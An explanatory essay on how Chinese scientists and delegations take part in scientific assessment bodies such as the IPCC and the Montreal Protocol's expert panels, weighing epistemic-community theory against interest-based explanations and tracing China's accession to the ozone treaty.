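# Chinese participation in scientific assessment bodies and cooperation on global threats

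## What a scientific assessment body is and who represents a country in it

A scientific assessment body is a group of experts that governments convene to review existing research on a problem, usually without doing new research. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which was founded in 1988 and has 195 member governments. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has three expert panels. Governments have recently begun similar efforts on artificial intelligence, including the International AI Safety Report and a United Nations scientific panel. China takes part through scientists, who write and lead assessments, and through delegations of officials, sometimes including scientists, who speak for the government in meetings.

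Including Chinese scientists on scientific assessment bodies may make China more likely to cooperate against the threat being assessed, or it may mainly give Beijing influence over the text. Bert Bolin, the first chair of the IPCC, argued early on for inclusion because many countries, especially developing ones, do not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had no part. *Governments*, by the international relations scholar Hannah Hughes, repeats his argument but leaves open the possibility that governments use their place in the process to delay action. The same country could trust an assessment more because it took part and still use its place to delay action. Much depends on who represents the country and which parts of the assessment the rules let them change.

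### Assessment, research and negotiation

Assessment authors read other people's findings, judge how good the evidence is and how far the studies agree, and put the result in words that a minister can use. The IPCC does no research itself and assesses the available literature, according to a public statement summarised by IISD, a policy institute that reports on environmental meetings. Its authors use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent. A delegate who asks to remove "very" is therefore asking to change the stated probability.

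Diplomats negotiating a treaty can write anything they all agree to, but the people who settle an IPCC summary cannot, at least in principle. Hughes, who observed several approval sessions, gives three reasons in *The Politics of Approval*. The summary rests on a long report, which is itself based on published literature. The report's authors are present and judge whether proposed wording still fits it. Scientists who oversaw the writing chair the meeting. These checks are much better at keeping out false sentences than at preventing vague wording or deletions, because a summary can leave something out without contradicting the report.

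### How an IPCC report comes about

The IPCC divides its work among three working groups, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation (cutting emissions). Two scientists co-chair each group, by convention one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs are members of the Bureau, the IPCC's elected leadership. Each working group produces a full assessment of a thousand pages or more, called the underlying report, and a Summary for Policymakers of about thirty pages.

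Governments decide what an IPCC report will cover before any author starts writing it. Under the procedures appended to the IPCC's governing principles (IPCC, 2013), experts at a scoping meeting draft an outline. The Panel, meaning the member governments in plenary, then decides whether to have a report and agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget. If governments remove a heading at this stage, no one is assigned to write that section.

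The next step is choosing authors. Each government has a focal point, an office that links the IPCC to the country's scientists and submits a list of nominees. Observer organisations can also nominate people. The leaders of the working group select authors from these lists and may add others whose publications they know, so a government can help its scientists get chosen but doesn't fully control the selection. Competition is stiff. For the sixth assessment report (AR6), *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, another chapter by Hughes, records 2,858 nominations from 105 countries. Selectors look at publication records, but they must also balance scientific views, regions, gender, and new and experienced authors. A chapter team should have at least one author from a developing country and normally two or more. The IPCC counts China as a developing country, so its scientists are in the same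 category as those of Mali or the Maldives, although China's research system is far larger.

Drafting then runs through three reviews:

1. Experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks.
2. Governments and experts comment on the second draft and on the first version of the summary, for at least eight weeks. Each government sends one integrated set of comments.
3. Governments comment in writing on the revised summary before the meeting that settles it.

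Authors must consider review comments but need not accept them, and independent review editors oversee how they do this. After the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies online.

Line-by-line approval of the summary comes last. Sessions are scheduled for about five days, and most run through at least one night. Staff project the summary on a screen, a co-chair introduces a sentence, and the authors responsible for it explain the evidence from the podium. Delegates ask for changes, and the authors say whether each change fits the underlying report. When the plenary can't agree, the chair refers the dispute to a contact group, a smaller meeting where the objecting delegations work on the wording with the authors. Some delegates send photographs of a proposed sentence to their capital or telephone a minister.

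No delegation holds a formal veto. The *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (IPCC, 2013) require delegations to do their best to reach consensus. If they cannot agree on the text of a report, the differing views are recorded on request. The prospect of being named can deter objections. In 1995 the Saudi delegation dropped an objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. But the meeting has to end with a summary, so a delegation that keeps objecting late in the session can often get a passage deleted, as happened to figures on national emissions in Berlin in 2014. Governments also add text. The AR6 summary on mitigation grew from 31 to 53 pages during its approval session.

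What governments may change depends on the document, and the IPCC has a separate term for each level of endorsement. *Approval* applies to the summaries and means that delegations have discussed and agreed the text line by line. *Acceptance* applies to the underlying reports and means that delegations agree the material gives a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view", without having discussed and agreed it line by line. *Adoption* is section-by-section endorsement and applies to the longer part of the synthesis report that closes each cycle. Lead authors remain responsible for the chapters. After acceptance, authors may still alter a chapter where needed to make it consistent with the approved summary, but they must list those changes in writing.

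A finding that delegations cut from the summary normally stays in the chapter, where any researcher can look it up, but it loses most of its audience. Authors told Hughes that the people who read whole chapters are mostly reviewers, colleagues and students, while the summary is used in ministers' speeches and climate negotiations.

### Scientists and delegates

An IPCC author is responsible for what a chapter claims about the evidence, while a delegate is accountable to a government. Authors and delegates do not always agree on how their roles differ. At that same session in 1995, the head of the Saudi delegation told an author that his job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion".

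Some people have ties to both the scientific and the government side of an assessment. When the IPCC began, its members wanted the heads of working groups to be, where possible, the principal delegates of their own countries. The roles have since become more separate, but lists of national delegations still include Bureau members, and a country with a Bureau member learns early what is coming. The government whose delegation later takes the floor may also have nominated an author and may pay that author's salary. These ties do not make the author a mouthpiece, but they do make the number of Chinese names on a title page poor evidence of either independence or control.

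Counting delegates is not a much better measure of influence. By the time of the fourth assessment report (AR4) in 2007, China was sending one of the largest delegations to approval sessions. But in the AR6 sessions of the three working groups, it ranked eighth in recorded interventions, with about 3 per cent of the total, against 15 per cent for India, 11 for Saudi Arabia and 9 for the United States. These figures suggest that Chinese officials did not dominate the debate, but they don't establish how much influence the officials had. The published record doesn't name the countries that speak in contact groups, and, as Hughes points out, a government that shares the Saudi position can stay quiet and let the Saudi delegation lose goodwill by arguing for it.

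### Bodies whose members take no instructions

Governments receive the reports of the ozone treaty's expert panels but do not approve them line by line. Under Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, the parties (the governments that have joined the treaty) use these reports to review their controls on chemicals at least every four years. The three panels cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics.

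For the science panel's 1998 assessment, 124 scientists reviewed the second drafts by mail. Then 73 participants met for five days in the Swiss village of Les Diablerets, where they decided the final changes to the chapters and prepared the executive summary themselves, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1998). Authors, review editors and invited reviewers still agree on the summary's main messages at their own review meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026).

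Members of the technology panel serve in a personal capacity. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, they accept no instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups, regardless of who nominated them, and nobody who currently represents a party may serve. The experts approve reports by consensus and include minority views.

Governments still have a good deal of power. They decide what questions each four-yearly assessment must answer. Only a government can nominate a member of the technology panel, the country's focal point must agree, and the parties together make the appointment, for up to four years at a time. A scientist out of favour at home therefore has less chance of being chosen than in the IPCC, whose working groups can pick people from outside the nomination lists. Serving in a personal capacity also doesn't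 change who pays an expert's wages. To address this, the parties require members to declare their funding, their employment and any significant advice they give a government on carrying out the Protocol. Members may withhold details on grounds such as national security, but then they must stay out of discussions on the subject.

There is little evidence that this arrangement explains the ozone treaty's success, or that line-by-line approval explains the slower progress on climate. Andresen, Baral and colleagues (2018), in *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, compared six environmental regimes and concluded that the design of the advisory body matters but seldom decides the outcome. Political conflict matters more, and climate policy faces far more of it than ozone policy did.

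### The channels open to a state

Suppose an assessment of an industrial solvent contains this sentence: "Releases have doubled since 2010, mostly from factories in three countries, and very likely cause liver disease in people living nearby." One of the three countries has a seat in the body and has six ways to affect what ministers eventually read.

| Channel | What the state does | What could happen to the sentence |
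|---|---|---|
| Nominating experts | Puts forward a chemist who knows the local measurements | "Have doubled" becomes "have risen by 60 to 80 per cent", with better studies behind it |
| Holding leadership posts | Has a co-chair who oversees the drafting of the summary | The sentence moves out of the headline findings, or into them |
| Commenting on drafts | Asks for releases per person as well as totals | A clause appears: "though releases per person are higher elsewhere" |
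| Approving outline and text | Objects to singling out countries | "Mostly from factories in three countries" disappears |
| Setting timetables and budgets | Holds out for a later delivery date, or for less money | The wording stays the same but arrives after the treaty talks it was meant to inform |
| Supplying or withholding data | Opens the factories' records, or keeps them shut | Without the records, "have doubled" shrinks to "may have risen" |

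In one real case, the Chinese government objected in written comments that the draft mitigation summary of 2014 dwelt on emissions from 2000 to 2010 and neglected long-term and per-person figures. In April, Keating (2026) reported in *Q&A*, an explainer for the climate publication Carbon Brief, that governments had gone five sessions in a row without agreeing when the working groups should deliver their parts of the seventh assessment report (AR7). Governments also have influence through funding, because the IPCC depends on their donations and the Panel must agree all spending.

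Of these channels, the ozone panels almost entirely close the approval of text, and they narrow another by barring current representatives from serving as technology experts. They leave the data channel wide open, because an assessment body has no inspectors and its authors can review only what someone has been able to measure and publish.

Several of the changes in the table make the sentence better. The chemist corrects an overestimate, and it is reasonable to want to know releases per person. Hughes finds that most government interventions swap words or reorder sentences, which sometimes helps the reader. A Chinese edit should therefore be judged by whether it moved the summary closer to the underlying report or further from it, and is not in itself a sign of obstruction. Outsiders can often check this for approved text, because the drafts are public and reporters cover the plenary. Checking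 is much harder for data, because a study that nobody could carry out leaves nothing to compare. As a result, the public record makes wording fights look like a larger share of state influence than they are.

Scientists can also influence the ministries that nominate them. After years of work on a chapter, a scientist knows the evidence, and the foreign colleagues who produced it, better than almost anyone in the ministry, though officials may not listen to what the scientist tells them.

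## The theory that shared expertise leads states to cooperate

In the best-known theory of when officials listen to scientists, expert advice is a cause of international cooperation. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, argued that governments facing an unfamiliar technical problem often do not know what their own interests are. Experts can tell them, and if the experts in several capitals agree, their governments may adopt similar policies. Haas, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, called such a group of experts an epistemic community.

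States may cooperate for simpler reasons, because a strong state forces weaker ones to or because each expects to gain. Haas accepted that power and domestic pressure constrain governments, but he thought governments still have a lot of choice, and that they choose according to how they understand the problem.

### From uncertainty to common policy

The process begins with uncertainty. A policy may work only if other states adopt it too, and its consequences may be impossible to estimate without specialist knowledge. A minister can't judge from ordinary political experience how dangerous a chemical reaction in the stratosphere is. Even a leader who cares only about staying in office can't be sure which policy would help, because nobody yet knows who will gain or lose. Officials don't always notice how little they know, so they often seek advice only after a crisis. Sometimes experts cause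 the crisis by publishing an alarming result.

The advice comes from a network whose members share four things. For the ozone layer, they would look roughly like this:

- values that give them a reason to act, such as the belief that governments should protect people from avoidable skin cancer
- beliefs about causes, here that chlorine from industrial chemicals destroys ozone
- tests of validity, meaning agreed ways of judging whether a measurement or a model is good enough to rely on
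- a policy aim, in this case limits on the chemicals

Haas required all four, which distinguishes an epistemic community from other groups that lobby governments. He expected its members to withdraw from the debate if new data contradicted their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. Economists as a whole are a profession rather than an epistemic community because they share methods but not a policy aim, though Keynesian economists might qualify. Epistemic communities set their own tests of validity, and Haas did not claim that their beliefs are correct, since his theory concerns their influence.

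Most scholars who borrowed the term dropped the strict definition. In *Epistemic Communities*, a review of the field, Dunlop (2011) found 638 works that cited Haas's article but few that checked whether the experts they studied shared the four features. Many used the phrase for any group of experts who advise a government. By the strict definition, the scientists who write an IPCC chapter are not automatically an epistemic community, since they may agree about the evidence but disagree about what to do.

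Members need access to officials as well as a message. They get it by taking posts in ministries, advisory bodies and international secretariats, or by briefing the people who hold those posts. Haas suggested looking for names that recur on delegation lists and among the drafters of background papers. With access, members can tell officials directly where the national interest lies, or can draw attention to some aspect of the problem and let officials work out where it lies. Policies then converge either because experts in several countries give the same advice or because experts persuade one government, which presses the others.

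Shared expertise can fail to produce cooperation in several ways, some of which Haas named himself. Leaders may consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. They may ask for more data as a reason to wait. Experts may also agree that cooperation isn't worthwhile. The effort to make international agreements on commodity trade collapsed when better knowledge showed that there would be no joint gains. So shared expertise should produce cooperation only when the experts' beliefs about causes imply a need for it.

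### The CFC study and countries outside the network

Haas tested the theory on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs release chlorine in the stratosphere, where it destroys ozone. The amount of ozone loss was very hard to predict. According to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas's article in the same special issue, at least 192 chemical reactions take place in the stratosphere, and most models omitted many of them. The results also depended on guesses about future emissions. The projected harm to public health was 90 per cent greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year than if they grew by 1.2 per cent. Governments therefore faced the kind of uncertainty that the theory requires.

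Haas drew on more than 35 interviews and on files from the US State Department and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). He concluded that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers had affected the timing and strictness of CFC controls. Its members gathered information, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Their methods ranged from persuading individuals to taking control of decision-making channels. But Haas thought their most important effect was indirect, because influencing the United States and the chemical company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, changed the conditions under which every other government and firm had to decide.

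American pressure was considerable. Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, describes a campaign run through US ambassadors, with American scientists travelling abroad to argue that the evidence justified controls. American environmental groups tried to influence opinion in Europe and Japan. They were effective enough in Britain that the British government asked the State Department in April 1987 to restrain them.

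Most of the experts in the ozone network were American. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's work, lists researchers at NASA and several US universities, two State Department officials, Paul Crutzen in Germany and Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey. Such a network can affect a government that has nobody in it, even if that government accepts none of the science. Foreign customers may stop buying refrigerators that contain CFCs, a supplier may switch to other chemicals, and a treaty may restrict trade with countries that stay out.

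Haas therefore makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that experts changed how American officials understood their country's interests. The second is that the United States, once persuaded, changed every other country's incentives. China's accession to the Montreal Protocol could support the second claim even if no Chinese official had learned anything from atmospheric scientists. Haas interviewed people in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters, so his interviews offer little evidence of what officials in Beijing believed.

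Another problem is who counts as a member of the community. The chart includes Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators. If officials who favoured controls belong to the community by definition, we would expect it to shape American policy even if expertise had no influence. Evidence that expertise mattered would have to show that scientists changed Benedick's mind, or that people whose minds they had changed gave him the job.

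### Other explanations of the ozone treaty

The political scientist Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), also gave people like Benedick a central role, but she saw them as knowledge brokers who interpret research for policymakers, not as carriers of a scientific consensus. *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, a chapter from a book on the IPCC, summarises her argument. Many ozone scientists were reluctant to say what governments should do, and once they had published, anyone could use their findings, including opponents of controls. The science did not settle the political dispute, and each side framed the findings to suit its case. Haas and Litfin agree that knowledge mattered. They disagree about whether agreement on the facts pushes governments towards a particular policy, or whether someone with a policy in mind must first decide which facts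 to stress.

The timing of the treaty gives Litfin some support. Farman and two colleagues reported large ozone losses over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* records that it was October before the Harvard scientist Michael McElroy told a Senate hearing there was "no longer reason to doubt" that industrial chlorine was largely responsible. When governments signed, the hole was the most alarming observation available and had no settled explanation. A broker could have used it as a reason to act or as a reason to wait for an explanation. This counts against the popular story in which scientists proved the case and governments then responded, but it doesn't refute Haas, who expects experts to matter most when the facts are unclear.

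That story usually includes a worried public as well. Dialogue Earth, an environmental publication, disputes this, citing an American poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which ozone depletion ranked only fourteenth. Grundmann thinks public concern, which scientists campaigning for controls helped stir up, did more than the official assessments. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Grundmann measured newspaper coverage, which he thinks politicians watch more closely than polls. In the weeks before the signing, the *New York Times* alone published eight articles on the subject, and the German press published two.

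In *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994), Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta predicted a state's position from only two factors: how badly the environmental problem would hurt it and how much it would cost to cut the pollution.

| | Cutting pollution is cheap | Cutting pollution is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| The state is highly vulnerable | Pusher: demands strict controls | Intermediate: torn between the two |
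| The state is not very vulnerable | Bystander: has little reason to object or to lead | Dragger: resists controls |

They compared these predictions with the positions industrial countries took on the Montreal Protocol and on a 1985 agreement to cut sulphur emissions, and found a reasonable fit. If they are right, a state may listen to its scientists and still act as its costs and exposure to harm would lead us to expect. One weakness is that a government can't always observe its own exposure. In 1980, governments had to rely on the kind of experts Haas was writing about to estimate their vulnerability to ozone loss. The interest-based explanation is strongest where a country can see the damage for itself, as with smog, and weakest where the damage is invisible or decades away.

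Costs also change, and companies strongly influence them. Falkner argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that firms had "technological power", because governments could eliminate CFCs only as fast as industry produced substitutes and never seriously considered developing their own. DuPont had spent about $70 million researching substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. In 1986 it revived the research and announced that it would support an international cap on the growth of CFC emissions, which broke the industry's united opposition. Many observers suspected that DuPont hoped to create a market in which it had a head start.

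Falkner's best evidence comes from after 1987. DuPont and some other producers expanded their output of HCFCs, close relatives of CFCs that do less damage to ozone, while the British firm ICI moved faster towards HFCs, which contain no chlorine. American and European negotiating positions then diverged along the same lines. The Europeans, except for France, pressed for an early end to some of the transitional chemicals, although it was the United States that had demanded strict controls a few years earlier. Since both sides had the same science, this reversal is explained better by what their companies were selling than by what their experts believed.

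Even so, business interests do not fully replace Haas's explanation. Falkner lists growing scientific evidence among the reasons industry leaders changed course in the mid-1980s, and Haas notes that atmospheric scientists employed by industry stuck to their conclusions when these went against their company's immediate interests. The most likely explanation is that the evidence helped to change DuPont's position, and DuPont then made agreement easier for everyone else. After 1986, the science, the interests of the main Western governments and the plans of the largest producer all broadly supported a treaty, so it is hard to tell which of them caused it.

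### When power listens to science

At a 1985 climate meeting in Villach, Austria, 89 participants from 29 countries agreed that some warming now appeared inevitable. A follow-up workshop in 1987 suggested cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 66 per cent, and a conference in Toronto in 1988 called for industrial countries to cut theirs by 20 per cent by 2005. These experts had a diagnosis and a policy aim, and some had access to ministers, but governments did not adopt the cuts. The US Department of Energy, which opposed action, complained that the Villach meeting had not involved government officials, and Washington proposed an intergovernmental body to assess the science. This proposal led to the creation of the IPCC.

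Haas had doubted from the start that his theory would work well here. In 1990 he pointed to American resistance, the expense of cutting emissions and its unequal distribution. In later work he also blamed the design of the IPCC, which he saw as an attempt by governments to regain control of scientists who had pushed the issue up the agenda too quickly. *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics* quotes his view that the IPCC's founders meant "to keep science on a tight leash". Haas argued that politicians listen to science when it provides "usable knowledge", meaning findings that are accurate and that they can act on. Experts have to develop this knowledge in a setting protected from political interference and then take it to decision-makers. In Haas's view the IPCC lacks this independence, because governments elect its chair and can block an effective advocate.

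Critics reply that no such protected setting exists. Peter Newell, a scholar of climate politics, found that IPCC authors censor themselves and select evidence with governments in mind, so governments influence experts as well as the other way around. Haas could take this as proof of his point about the IPCC, but the critics are making a general claim about expert advice, including advice on ozone. His reply also makes the theory harder to test, because it can credit experts whenever governments act and blame the experts' lack of independence whenever governments don't. To avoid this, researchers have to judge a body's independence before looking at what governments did with its reports. Andresen and colleagues compared environmental regimes and found that the design of the advisory body was seldom decisive, which gives Haas little support.

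The assessments may have mattered less in the ozone case than their reputation suggests. In the early 1980s six bodies, including NASA, the European Community and the British government, were each producing their own report, and industry exploited the differences between them. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, brought the researchers together in a single international assessment, which appeared in 1986. Grundmann thinks governments clearly used this and later reports to justify controls, but he is less sure that the reports drove them. A single report does at least leave opponents without a rival one to cite, though that is a smaller effect than helping a government understand its interests.

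*Global Environmental Assessments* (edited by Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson, 2006) draws on case studies of many assessments and finds that a report tends to influence people who find it salient, credible and legitimate. A report is salient to people if it bears on a decision they face, credible if they believe its facts and methods, and legitimate if they think the process was fair and took their concerns into account. These judgements depend on the user, so readers in Oslo can consider a report legitimate even if readers in Delhi do not. A Chinese agriculture official might ignore a global average temperature but closely read a passage on wheat yields in northern China, provided that it used measurements the official trusted and that Chinese scientists helped write it.

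Bolin argued for including scientists from developing countries mostly on grounds of legitimacy, while Haas worries mostly about credibility, and improving one can weaken the other. Line-by-line approval gives governments a reason to stand behind a summary, but it also gives sceptics a reason to suspect that politics shaped the wording. There is no general rule for determining which effect is larger. For a government already suspicious of foreign science, the gain in legitimacy could well outweigh the loss of independence. If so, Haas's advice to keep governments out would be bad advice for securing China's participation.

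Participation can also give a state better arguments for pursuing a separate policy. Dunlop studied the disputes between the United States and the European Union over growth hormones in livestock. The two sides' expert communities interpreted the same evidence differently, and each side used its own experts to defend its policy. Training more Chinese specialists on a threat therefore does not necessarily bring Chinese policy closer to that of other states. The effect depends largely on whether those specialists learn to apply the same tests of validity as their foreign colleagues.

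### How participation might change Chinese officials

In *Social States* (2007), Alastair Iain Johnston, a specialist on Chinese foreign policy at Harvard, studied how participating in international security institutions affected Chinese diplomats. He covered the years from 1980 to 2000, when China went from newcomer to regular participant. He distinguished three ways in which participation can change behaviour.

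In mimicking, new delegates who don't know how the institution works copy what others do, set up the same kinds of offices at home and learn the vocabulary. Social influence works through reputation. Delegates want the group's approval and dislike being isolated, so they may accept something they still think is a bad deal. Persuasion changes what delegates believe about the problem or their country's goals.

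Johnston studied China's participation in the Conference on Disarmament, the nuclear test ban treaty, the convention on certain conventional weapons, and a regional security forum run by South-East Asian states. He concluded that Chinese officials made more cooperative and self-constraining commitments because of their growing contact with these institutions. For example, China signed the test ban in 1996 even though it had carried out far fewer nuclear tests than the United States or the Soviet Union and a ban would leave it permanently behind. Johnston attributed this largely to social influence, since China's reputation would have suffered badly if it had been seen to block a treaty that most of the world wanted.

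Only persuasion resembles what Haas described. Foot, reviewing the book, stresses that it is about individuals and groups, not the state as a whole, and that Johnston allows for cooperation without any change of belief. An observer in the meeting room may be unable to tell whether a delegation has been persuaded. One sign would be that it takes the same position in a closed drafting group as in a full plenary, since a delegation worried about its reputation has less reason to do so when fewer people are watching. Another would be that it keeps cooperating when the other members stop caring.

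Johnston's evidence needs some care when applied to scientific assessments. He studied diplomats who dealt with weapons and worked under governments keen to be accepted, and his study ends in 2000. China now has far more power to shape institutions, and presumably less need to copy them. Scientists may be easier to persuade than diplomats because they already share methods with their foreign colleagues, but they are further from policy decisions and, unlike diplomats, may have no direct way to pass their views to a ministry.

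### The selection problem and four tests

Suppose ten countries are deciding whether to join an expert panel on a pesticide. Five already have a cheap replacement and join, expecting the panel to recommend a ban. The other five depend on the pesticide and stay out. Three years later, only the five members have banned it. Someone who simply compared members with non-members would credit the panel with all five bans, although each would have happened without it.

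States may join bodies whose conclusions already suit them. This selection problem is subtler in the IPCC, where nearly every state is a member, but governments still choose how much effort to make, which experts to nominate and which topics to take seriously. A government that has decided to build a solar industry has good reason to send more scientists to a climate assessment. If its climate policy then becomes more ambitious, the industrial plan may explain both the policy and the scientists' participation. Johnston dealt with the problem by choosing cases in which cooperation appeared to go against China's material power. Few cases of scientific assessment meet that condition, but four questions help to distinguish cases where participation influenced policy from those where the two merely coincided.

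One test of the theory is whether Chinese officials' views changed before China's material interests did. Those interests include the price of a substitute, a foreign grant or the threat of a trade ban. If officials described a threat as serious while action was still expensive, expertise may have persuaded them. If they first did so in the same year that they were offered money for new factories, it probably didn't. The dates of internal reports and speeches therefore matter more than the date China signed an agreement.

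An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the influence of China's foreign policy experts depends on how close their institutions are to the party-state and how clearly leaders signal that they want advice. Leaders may listen to experts at more distant institutions when they want advice, and may ignore even well-placed ones when they don't. An impressive record abroad is therefore weak evidence that Chinese experts gained access to policymakers at home. A commissioned report or briefing would be better evidence if it came before a decision and departed from the official line at the time, because leaders also consult experts to endorse decisions they have already made.

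A single case of China accepting something against its own interests is better evidence for the theory than many years of attending meetings. China might accept figures that show its emissions to be higher than it had claimed, open its records to foreign scientists, or agree to wording that will weaken its position in a negotiation. Accepting a report that says the world is warming is weaker evidence, because it requires a government to give up very little. A refusal is also informative, although a government may believe a finding and still object to publishing it.

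To test whether a state would have acted anyway, Haas recommended comparing countries with and without an active expert community, and comparing the same country before and after the community became active. This is difficult for China, which has few close equivalents and belongs to most of the bodies in question. Comparisons within China are more practical, for example between two pollutants that were equally costly to control when an international assessment covered only one of them. Policy details can also help. If a Chinese regulation uses the same list of chemicals or the same unusual baseline year that an assessment proposed, the officials who wrote it had probably read the assessment, though they may have wanted to regulate before reading it.

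## The ozone panels, from China's accession to the CFC-11 emissions

The ozone treaty allows a fairly clean check on whether Chinese officials took a threat seriously before they had a material reason to, because the trade restrictions and foreign money arrived on known dates. A harder test came in 2018, when scientists reported that somebody was releasing a banned CFC in large quantities. A year later they traced a good part of it to eastern China.

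CFCs do their damage because they are so stable. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over some years they drift up to the ozone layer, which lies between about 10 and 50 kilometres above the ground. Ultraviolet light there splits off a chlorine atom, and two reactions follow:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, passes it to a free oxygen atom and comes out unchanged. It can repeat this cycle thousands of times before another reaction binds it in a harmless compound. Over Antarctica, ice clouds free chlorine from such compounds during winter, and spring sunlight then sets off the rapid ozone loss known as the ozone hole.

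### How China came to join

In 1984, before there was an ozone treaty to join, Tang Xiaoyan, a professor at Peking University, began to study the effects of ozone loss and how much China might add to it. Zhao and Ortolano (2003) found that Tang's research attracted national attention and led Song Jian, head of the State Science and Technology Commission, to send observers to a UNEP working group in Rome in May 1986. Their study, *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, drew on interviews that Zhao held with Chinese officials, mostly in 1997.

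China nevertheless stayed out of the Protocol the following year. The State Council, China's cabinet, asked the National Environmental Protection Agency to work out the costs and benefits of signing, and the ministries disagreed. The Ministry of Chemical Industry worried that plants would have to close, most of which had only just opened. The State Planning Commission thought that China lacked the money and technology to replace CFCs and that the treaty would slow growth. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised the makers of household refrigerators, wanted to join because Article 4 of the Protocol bars members from trading CFCs, or products that contain them, with non-members.

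They eventually agreed on a condition. China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help for developing countries.

China could delay joining the Protocol because it was already the largest producer and consumer of ozone-depleting chemicals in the developing world, and its output could grow quickly enough to offset much of the members' cuts. At the first meeting of the parties, in Helsinki in 1989, the Chinese delegation proposed an international fund, and India made the same demand. Both argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay most of the cost of repairing it. In London in 1990 the parties amended the Protocol and created an interim Multilateral Fund, which became permanent two years later. China ratified the London amendment in June 1991.

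### What science, trade, time and money each contributed

The 1987 text already contained the trade restrictions and a ten-year delay for developing countries, and China did not join. The main change in China's favour in 1990 was the funding, and China ratified within a year. Judging by timing alone, the Fund is the most likely deciding factor, and Zhao and Ortolano call it the dominant incentive. But it can't have been the only reason, because the trade restrictions were also becoming harder to accept as each country that joined closed another market to Chinese refrigerators.

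In Zhao and Ortolano's account, the ministries argue about who will pay and which factories will suffer, but none of them disputes that CFCs destroy ozone. Tang's research probably helped to settle that point early. The trip to Rome is the best Chinese evidence for Haas's theory, since it came before the trade rules and well before any offer of money. But sending observers to a meeting costs very little, and once joining would cost money, the scientists could not win the decision by themselves.

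The delay mattered most for China's conduct as a member. Industrial countries phased out CFCs in 1996, while developing countries had until 2010, with a freeze from 1999 at their average level for 1995 to 1997. Chinese demand rose rapidly in the meantime. By 1997 China produced 34 per cent of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals and consumed 30 per cent. A government expecting such a freeze has little reason to limit CFCs early, because growth before and during the base years raises the level at which it will be frozen.

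The Fund pays the extra cost of switching, so a refrigerator maker can claim for converting its foam line but not for building a new factory. To qualify, a government must submit a country programme, set up a national ozone office and report its figures every year. China had done all this by 1993, but in 1996 its production was 94 per cent above the voluntary target in its own programme and its consumption was 65 per cent above. This was partly because the environment agency ran everything from Beijing and left out the local bureaus that normally enforce its rules. Some bureaus suspected that the agency wanted to keep control of the Fund's money. The agency involved the bureaus from 1997, and China met the freeze on CFCs on time and the freeze on halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) ahead of its 2002 deadline.

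By 1999 the ozone office had more than 40 staff, half of them temporary, when the whole environment administration had about 200. The staff could travel and train abroad and had grants to hand out, so they had good reasons to keep the treaty working whatever their views on ozone depletion. Officials outside the office cared about China's image, and cooperating on ozone was a cheaper way to look responsible than acting on climate change. The government spent about $2.2 million to host the treaty's meetings in Beijing in 1999, and when the Fund ran short in 1994, it offered to take its own payments later so that other countries could have theirs.

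The money also made the figures less reliable. Industrial ministries could claim more if they reported higher consumption, and until 1997 the agency had no independent way to check their reports. Meanwhile, more than 1,000 small foam makers received nothing from the Fund, and many had heard of neither the Fund nor the rules on CFCs. Investigators encountered foam makers again two decades later, when they searched for the source of the new emissions.

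The parties added methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, to the treaty in a 1992 amendment. When Zhao and Ortolano wrote, more than a decade after the London talks, China had still not ratified that amendment or any later one. The environment administration wanted to, but the Ministry of Agriculture and the state tobacco monopoly objected that nobody had shown that the alternatives would work in Chinese soils. The same panels assessed methyl bromide and CFCs, and a Chinese scientist was by then helping to lead one of them. But the two chemicals differed in the cost of giving them up and the strength of the ministries that used them. China also needed aid to test the alternatives to methyl bromide, but could get little more without ratifying first.

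### Chinese members of the panels

China joined the Montreal Protocol before it had members on the panels, so panel membership cannot explain why it joined. According to UNEP's *Assessment Panels*, UNEP began setting up the panels in 1988 and the parties approved them in 1989, when China was not yet a party. Tang became a co-chair of the environmental effects panel in 1993. *Professor Xiaoyan Tang*, the Ozone Secretariat's obituary published after her death in June 2025, records that she held the post until 2012 and oversaw five of the four-yearly assessments. She was also one of ten editors of UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol*, which combined the findings of all the panels for governments.

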